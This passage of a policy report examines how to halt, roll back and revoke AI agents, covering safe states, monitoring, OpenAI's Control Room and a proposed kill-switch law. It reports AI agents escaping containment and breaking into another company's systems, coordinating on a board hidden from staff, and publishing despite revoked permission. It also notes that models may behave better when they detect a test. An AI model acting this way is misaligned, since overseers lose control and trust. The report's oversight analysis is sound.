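Santos-Grueiro's guarantees do not cover completion or recovery. A check just before the final step prevents that step from running without authorisation, but if earlier steps have already changed something, refusing the final one may leave the work half done.

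### A hospital's records, half moved

Suppose a hospital has an agent move 40,000 patient records from an old computer system to a new one. For each record, the agent locks the old version so that staff can read it but not change it, copies it, checks the copy, and switches the hospital's directory so that staff open the new version. A record takes ten seconds, and the agent handles 50 at a time. The hospital revokes the agent's authority when it has moved 20,000 records and has 50 in progress. (All the figures are invented.)

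If every service refuses the agent immediately, up to 50 records stay locked. A nurse who learns that a patient is allergic to penicillin can't add the allergy to a locked record. Zhu and Wang's procedure could still certify this state as quiescent, because nothing is running.

The hospital could instead let the agent finish the records in progress, which takes at most ten seconds and leaves none of them locked. This is the best choice if the agent has done nothing wrong and the hospital is only ending a contract. But if the hospital revoked the agent's authority because it was garbling drug doses, letting it finish could produce another 50 dangerous records.

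Another option is to undo the agent's work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts sagas, which database designers have long used, to AI agents. It describes how a saga splits a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action that reverses it. For a record in progress, the compensating action is to mark the partial copy as void and unlock the original, which takes seconds.

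Undoing the 20,000 finished records is much harder. At the agent's own speed of five records a second, it would take about 67 minutes. Staff have also been working in the new system, and if they have added notes to 600 of the records, switching the directory back would hide those notes, so someone has to copy them across first. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, records each correction as a new approved entry and never deletes the old one. In a hospital, that would let a doctor see later what a colleague had on screen when prescribing.

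A revoked agent shouldn't undo its own actions, and it can't once its credentials are revoked. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed operating layer for agents, requires separate authorisation for any compensating action. The hospital could give a small recovery program permission only to void partial copies and unlock originals. Bhatia and Neuman would go further and write the compensating action into the agent's credential when it is issued, because a task may pass to another company's agent, which receives only the credential and never saw the original plan.

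The recovery program also has to handle actions whose outcome is unknown. If the new system returned an error while saving a copy, it may have saved the copy anyway. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message alone doesn't prove that nothing happened. Repeating the request could give a patient two records, with later notes going into only one of them. *Agent libOS* blocks automatic repeats until there is enough evidence of what happened.

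Handing over to a person makes sense for decisions such as whether to move the 20,000 finished records back. Bhatia and Neuman argue that ordinary logs are a poor basis for such decisions, because developers design them for investigators looking back months later. The person needs a short summary of what the agent completed, what the system undid, what is still pending and what nobody can undo. In this case, it might list 20,000 records moved, 50 returned to the old system, 19,950 not started, and 300 emails already sent to family doctors. The person may be asleep, so the records must be in a state that can wait until morning.

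| Choice | Records left locked | Extra time | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Up to 50 | None | Staff can't update those patients' records |
| Finish the records in progress | None | 10 seconds | A faulty agent damages up to 50 more |
| Undo the records in progress | None | Seconds | The recovery program may misjudge an unknown outcome |
| Undo everything | None, once finished | About 67 minutes | Staff lose sight of notes added since the move |
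| Hand over at once | Up to 50 | Until someone responds | Nobody is available |

If the hospital distrusts the agent, the best course is to undo its work on the records in progress and then hand over the rest. Someone has to build the recovery program before the move begins, but few designers seem to plan for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back an agent's actions, and none measured how well an agent's outside effects could be undone after its authority lapsed.

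Bhatia and Neuman suspect that if mistakes become easy to reverse, developers will let agents guess more often. They would count every undo against the agent's reputation, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. Nobody has yet measured whether developers behave this way.

### Choosing a safe state beforehand

Stopping a machine where it is can create new dangers, even though standing still is the obvious safe state for many machines. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China. Gioino (2026) reports that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped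 cars being hit from behind.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). The power cut also took down mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of the danger hundreds of frozen cars could pose during an earthquake, flood or fire.

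It is reasonable for one faulty self-driving car to stop where it is on a quiet street. On an elevated road, the car has to keep driving for a few more minutes until it can park safely clear of traffic. Its operator should therefore withdraw permission to accept passengers first and permission to drive last.

The same idea applies to software, where the operator can withdraw an agent's authority in stages. The operator first stops the agent from starting new tasks, then reduces it to read-only access once its current work is finished or undone, and finally cancels all access. In the hospital, the first stage would last about ten seconds. During the second, staff could question the agent about what it had done, although they would have to check its answers. Software outside the agent must enforce a deadline for each stage, because an agent that never finished its current task could otherwise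 stay in the first stage indefinitely.

This order is wrong for some agents. An agent that is leaking patients' records does harm by reading and sending them, so the hospital should cut off its read access and outside connections first, even if that leaves some records locked. An operator has little time to work this out during an incident, so someone should choose the safe state and the order in which to withdraw access for each task before it starts.

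| Task | What a sudden stop can do | A safe state to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Moving records | Leave some locked | Every patient has one complete record that staff can edit |
| Driving | Block a road | Parked clear of traffic, with the doors unlocked |
| Blocking attackers | Let old blocks lapse | Existing blocks stay until a replacement takes over |
| Buying supplies | Leave orders open | No open orders, and suppliers know the agent has gone |
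| Renting a flat | Lose the deposit | The application is on hold until the user decides |

A little evidence suggests that agents will use a safe alternative if they have one. Santos-Grueiro had coding agents fix bugs and publish the result, and silently revoked their permission to publish to the live product. Without a check at the last step, three leading models published anyway in all 12 runs. With the check, none did, and in 11 of the 12 runs they published to a separate test version for which they still had permission. The instructions had named that alternative, so the models did not have to find it themselves.

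### The price of an easy stop

Anyone who can stop an agent can also stop any protection it provides, so an attacker may try to trigger a stop. Operators can require proof that a stop order is genuine, as armed forces do, but an attacker may not need to forge one. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, a malicious instruction planted in the letting agency's agent could cause the excessive demand for data. The user's own monitor would then halt the task, following its rules, and the user would lose the deposit. If last-moment checks refuse every action whenever they can't confirm an approval, an attacker can also stop all the agents that rely on the approval service by disabling it.

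Honest mistakes matter too, and the Wuhan stoppage shows how many machines one fault can halt at once.

In an invented example, a company needs to stop its security agent once a year, and each minute of delay in stopping it costs £1,000. Requiring a second confirmation adds ten minutes, which costs £10,000 a year. A one-click stop avoids this delay, but staff stop the agent by mistake four times a year and take 30 minutes to restore it each time. If a minute without protection costs £50 on average, the mistakes cost £6,000 a year, so the one-click stop looks better.

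That average leaves out attackers, who would choose when to trigger a stop. Suppose that once in ten years someone forges a stop just before an attack, when each unprotected minute costs £5,000. Thirty unprotected minutes would cost £150,000, which averages £15,000 a year. That raises the cost of the easy stop to £21,000 a year, about twice that of the slower one, assuming the second confirmation catches every forged or mistaken stop.

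A good safe state can reverse this result. If the agent's existing blocks stay in place after it stops and prevent nine tenths of the losses, the easy stop costs about £2,100 a year. The company can then afford to make stopping easy, though any customers the agent wrongly blocked will stay blocked until someone reviews the list.

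## Who may order a halt, and on what evidence

If a company lets its security agent block traffic but never counterattack, it has less authority to revoke in an emergency, whoever gives the order. The decision about what to delegate therefore comes before the decision about who may halt the agent. Feaver and Geers examined what to delegate in military computer networks by asking how much of the case for nuclear pre-delegation also applies there.

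A cyber attack can come as quickly and unexpectedly as a missile attack, and few political leaders understand the technology. Constant surprise also makes it hard to write careful conditions in advance. Feaver and Geers expected that cyber commanders might need looser instructions than Eisenhower gave his nuclear commanders, and that more junior officers would have to hold the authority. Both changes would make the authority harder to withdraw.

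Other parts of the nuclear case do not apply to cyber attacks. A ballistic missile's origin is clear, but a hacker can work through other people's computers in countries that won't help investigators, so a quick counterattack may hit the wrong target. Most cyber attacks do limited damage that victims can often repair, which gives leaders less reason to accept the risks of delegating.

These differences favour defensive authority. A network's defenders can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it, and unblock it if they were wrong. Feaver and Geers would allow this against an unknown attacker but would require defenders to positively identify the attacker before any significant retaliation. As an intermediate response, they consider ending a single harmful process on the attacking computer. If that is impossible, the defenders might shut down the whole computer, although it might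 also serve a hospital or another country's power grid.

Feaver and Geers doubt that pre-delegated cyber authority would stay limited to defence. Nuclear pre-delegation spread beyond air defence, and they think cyber authority is even more likely to spread because cyber weapons are less destructive. They also warn that rules set now may not suit later technology, which is a good reason to give any such authority an expiry date.

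Their 2017 reassurance that cyber operations mostly move at human speed, through many steps that defenders can spot, now looks outdated. Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute begins with an attack disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations and people made only a handful of decisions. Faster attacks strengthen the case for automatic blocking, but they don't help identify the attacker, so the case for automatic retaliation is as weak as before.

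### Putting the check outside the model

The attackers had persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli concludes that a safeguard inside a model is misled whenever the model is. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force, but Oktenli objects that it provides no mechanism to guarantee this. He wants a separate mechanism to check permission at the point of action, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI doesn't control.

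How much the agent may do alone would depend on the stakes. It could collect more sensor data or change position, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. The system would also turn to a person when it had less reason to trust its inputs, or when a proposed action didn't match its own assessment. For each request, the agent would act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort.

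Such a check reduces the harm that can occur when a stop order comes late. The invented software agent at the start of this report took 300 actions a minute and kept going for 93 seconds after trouble began. If one action in 1,000 is grave, the chance of at least one grave action in that time is about 37 per cent. Oktenli's check would block every grave action unless a person approved it, but someone would have to answer about 18 requests an hour. If one action in 100 counted as grave, there would be 180 requests an hour, or one every 20 seconds, and the person would soon be approving them without reading them.

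Oktenli himself warns that steps that look harmless individually can add up to harm, but his proposal deals less well with this danger. Each step may touch something unimportant, so a check based on the target would let it through. OpenAI had some experience of this problem in July 2026, when it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. Oktenli's article proposes a requirement but reports no tests, so it is unknown how well a check outside the model would work in practice.

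### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

The power to halt an agent is itself an authority that someone has to delegate. Feaver and Geers's reasoning supports delegating it, because halting is defensive and people can usually restart what they stopped. Whoever holds this power still needs to know that something is wrong.

During an internal security test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that staff didn't know existed. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which summarises the company's report, the internal service that carried the notes became unstable and failed on 4 July 2026. Staff began treating this as a security incident the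 next day, so the outage, rather than a monitor, seems to have exposed the agents.

OpenAI then paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour. The company estimates that the system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

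If OpenAI's system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false. Uncertainty is therefore supposed to lead to a pause, which reverses the usual burden of proof. At Knight Capital, nobody stopped trading until someone had established what was wrong.

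The size of the stakes shows when such a strict rule makes sense:

pause if (chance the alert is real × harm of letting it run) > (chance it is false × cost of a needless pause)

Suppose a needless pause costs £20,000 and a real breach left running costs £2 million. Staff should then pause the agent whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 1 per cent. With a threshold that low, it is reasonable to require conclusive proof of a false alarm before leaving the agent running.

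The rule is less strict during the half hour, because it lets the activity continue while staff investigate. Staff could instead pause the activity first and investigate afterwards. Suppose ten of 100 alerts are real, and staff spend the full 30 minutes on each real alert and ten minutes clearing each false one. Letting the activity continue would allow 300 minutes of real breaches, while pausing first would lose 900 minutes of legitimate work. Pausing first is therefore better if a minute of breach does more than three times as much damage as a minute of lost work, which seems likely for a model that may have reached the internet.

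The first public test of these arrangements went badly. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in the filtering of internet address requests to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert followed within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was top priority, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours earlier. Most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert.

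### Thirty-five seconds to stop a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. One is a central halt system called Control Room. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

A model produces output only when a program requests it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that each research job has an identifying number, which a monitor sends to Control Room if the job should stop. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because that software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions, much like the outdated records at Liu and colleagues' gateways. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay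 to zero.

The design avoids two common weaknesses. The halt works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into the program. And if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the models refuse all requests until it is working again. However, one fault could stop every frontier research job at once, though an interrupted experiment harms far fewer people than a hundred stalled taxis. The system covers OpenAI's frontier research, while the services its customers use have separate shutdown arrangements.

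Commands that a job issued before it was halted may still take effect. The number of agents also affects how much happens before a halt is complete. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds (an invented rate) and the halt took 35 seconds, they could take 35,000 actions in that time.

Even so, the halt is now the shortest part of the process. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to clear it. If both steps take the full time, the 35-second halt makes up about 1 per cent of the total.

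The remaining way to save time is to let software order the halt. In Control Room, a monitoring model can now pause a job by itself when the risk is high enough. OpenAI told members of Congress in September that it was working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. The monitor would then have a form of standing authority over other models, and someone would need to be able to revoke that authority if the monitor began stopping legitimate work.

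### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

OpenAI set all of these rules itself and can change them. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would legally require companies to be able to halt their AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

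These companies would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. They would also have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to take any of these steps, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify that compliance.

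The secretary could act only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
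- The system was in a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill itself applies only after an incident has happened, but it also covers incidents that cause no harm, because only the clause on deaths and damage requires any. An assistant that deleted its user's email against instructions could arguably meet the definition of loss of control, if it ran on a large enough model. The requirement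 that action be proportionate would then be the main protection against an excessive response.

The definitions might also miss the incident that made the subject urgent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a security evaluation, and an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release did most of the work. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped. But the bill seems to cover only systems that a company offers to others, so a model kept for internal research might still fall outside it.

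A company that thought an order was mistaken would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Both safeguards are slow. A company that lost its main product on a Monday might still be waiting for the secretary's answer on Saturday, and a court would probably take longer. The company would have little choice but to comply, because defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

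TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related objection, that a shutdown could interrupt businesses that rely on the model. The bill partly addresses this by asking the secretary to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing those rules. The bill doesn't repeat the instruction about infrastructure for emergency orders, although a hurried official would need it most then.

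The halt also reaches only systems under a company's control. An order to the developer won't stop a copy that someone runs on their own computers from downloaded weights. The reporting deadline also slows the government's response, since an agent could keep running for up to 15 days before the government hears of a problem. The power would be more useful against a company that knew about a problem and refused to act.

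Several groups concerned with AI risk support the bill, including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The bill went to the House Committee on Homeland Security and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### When the maker and the user disagree

Under the bill, a model's maker should be able to switch it off. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, makers should not have that power over systems that American forces depend on. The bill has no military exception. If it became law as written, a company that sold the same model to the public and the Pentagon might have to keep an off switch for the public's use of the model and give it up for the Pentagon's.

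Both the maker of a model and its user have a reasonable claim to order a halt. The maker can compare the model's behaviour across many customers, so it may discover a flaw that no single customer could see. The user knows what the model is currently doing and what would happen if it stopped. For example, a maker that disables a faulty targeting program may not know that it is guiding a missile defence battery under attack.

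If both parties are given the switch, they also have to decide whether either may use it alone. The figures in the table are invented, based on the assumption that each party would miss one real emergency in ten, has a 2 per cent chance of stopping the model by mistake in any year, and errs independently of the other.

| Who can stop the model | Real emergencies missed | Chance of a mistaken stop in a year |
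|---|---|---|
| One party | 10% | 2% |
| Either party alone | 1% | About 4% |
| Both parties, only by agreement | 19% | 0.04% |

Either party should be able to stop an agent that sorts email. For a missile battery, requiring both parties to agree would make mistaken stops very rare but would miss almost one real emergency in five. These figures don't account for deliberate misuse. A company might threaten to switch off a model in a contract dispute, and a government might keep using a model for something its maker considers criminal.

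Who can stop a model may depend on where it runs, whatever the contract allows. If it runs on the maker's computers, the maker can stop it even without the authority to do so. If the armed forces run a copy on an isolated network, only they can stop it, and a maker that discovers a dangerous flaw can only warn them.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would give the armed forces the power to halt AI systems in uses such as lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations against outside systems. A senior defence official would have to approve each use in writing. Before doing so, the official would have to ensure that trained operators had clear procedures for deactivating or overriding the system, including when they must do so. The mission would also need a fallback for continuing without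 the system.

This is probably the right arrangement during an operation, because the operators can foresee the consequences of a sudden stop and would bear them. A maker that objects to how its model is being used could still refuse to supply the next version. It would then withdraw its cooperation without interrupting a mission, much as Britain replaces its submarines' letters in port. But the arrangement offers no protection if the operators themselves are the problem. Someone else in the government would then need the authority to stop them and enough access to find out what they were doing.

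### Rehearsing a halt

Whoever can order a halt needs to know that it will work. Researchers have tested parts of the process, including whether models obey a stop request and whether a revocation reaches every gateway. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack its own containment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, those models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks, among other things. This work is valuable, but it tests how well OpenAI can contain a model, whereas a halt is meant to stop a model that has already escaped.

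A drill of the whole process would begin with a staged breach and end with a safe restart. There is little public evidence of such drills or how often they are held. The closest thing to a published result is the failed shutdown of 20 September, which was unplanned. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little to change this. It requires companies to maintain the ability to halt but doesn't require them to test it, and the government would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. The Act also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its switch might therefore discover a defect during an emergency and avoid a fine by fixing it within that period.

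The steps of a withdrawal suggest what a drill should measure.

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Notice | Time from the staged breach to the first alert, and how many breaches raised none |
| Decide | Time from the alert to an order, and who gave it |
| Deliver and comply | Time until the slowest agent stopped, and any agent the order never reached |
| Clean up | Actions that took effect after the halt, and any damage the halt caused |
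| Restart | Time until legitimate work resumed safely |

An average can hide a failure, as with Sahoo's drones. If 99 agents stop in one second and another runs for an hour, the average stopping time is about 37 seconds, which sounds acceptable.

How often a company should hold drills depends on how confident it needs to be that a halt will work. If a halt system passes 12 monthly drills without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After a year of successful daily drills, the upper limit would be about 0.8 per cent. A company can test the technical part daily by starting a harmless job and halting it, but it can't stage a full emergency every day, so it will always have weaker evidence about its staff than about its software. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should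 have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That documentation would naturally include drill results.

The full drills should therefore be as hard as possible. Staff should not know when a drill is coming, and some drills should take place at night with a key person unreachable. The agents shouldn't be able to recognise a drill, since a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Some of the staged alerts should be false, with a penalty for halting safe work. Otherwise a team could get a perfect score by stopping everything at the first alert, and would learn to do the same outside drills, where a needless halt might switch off something people depend on.
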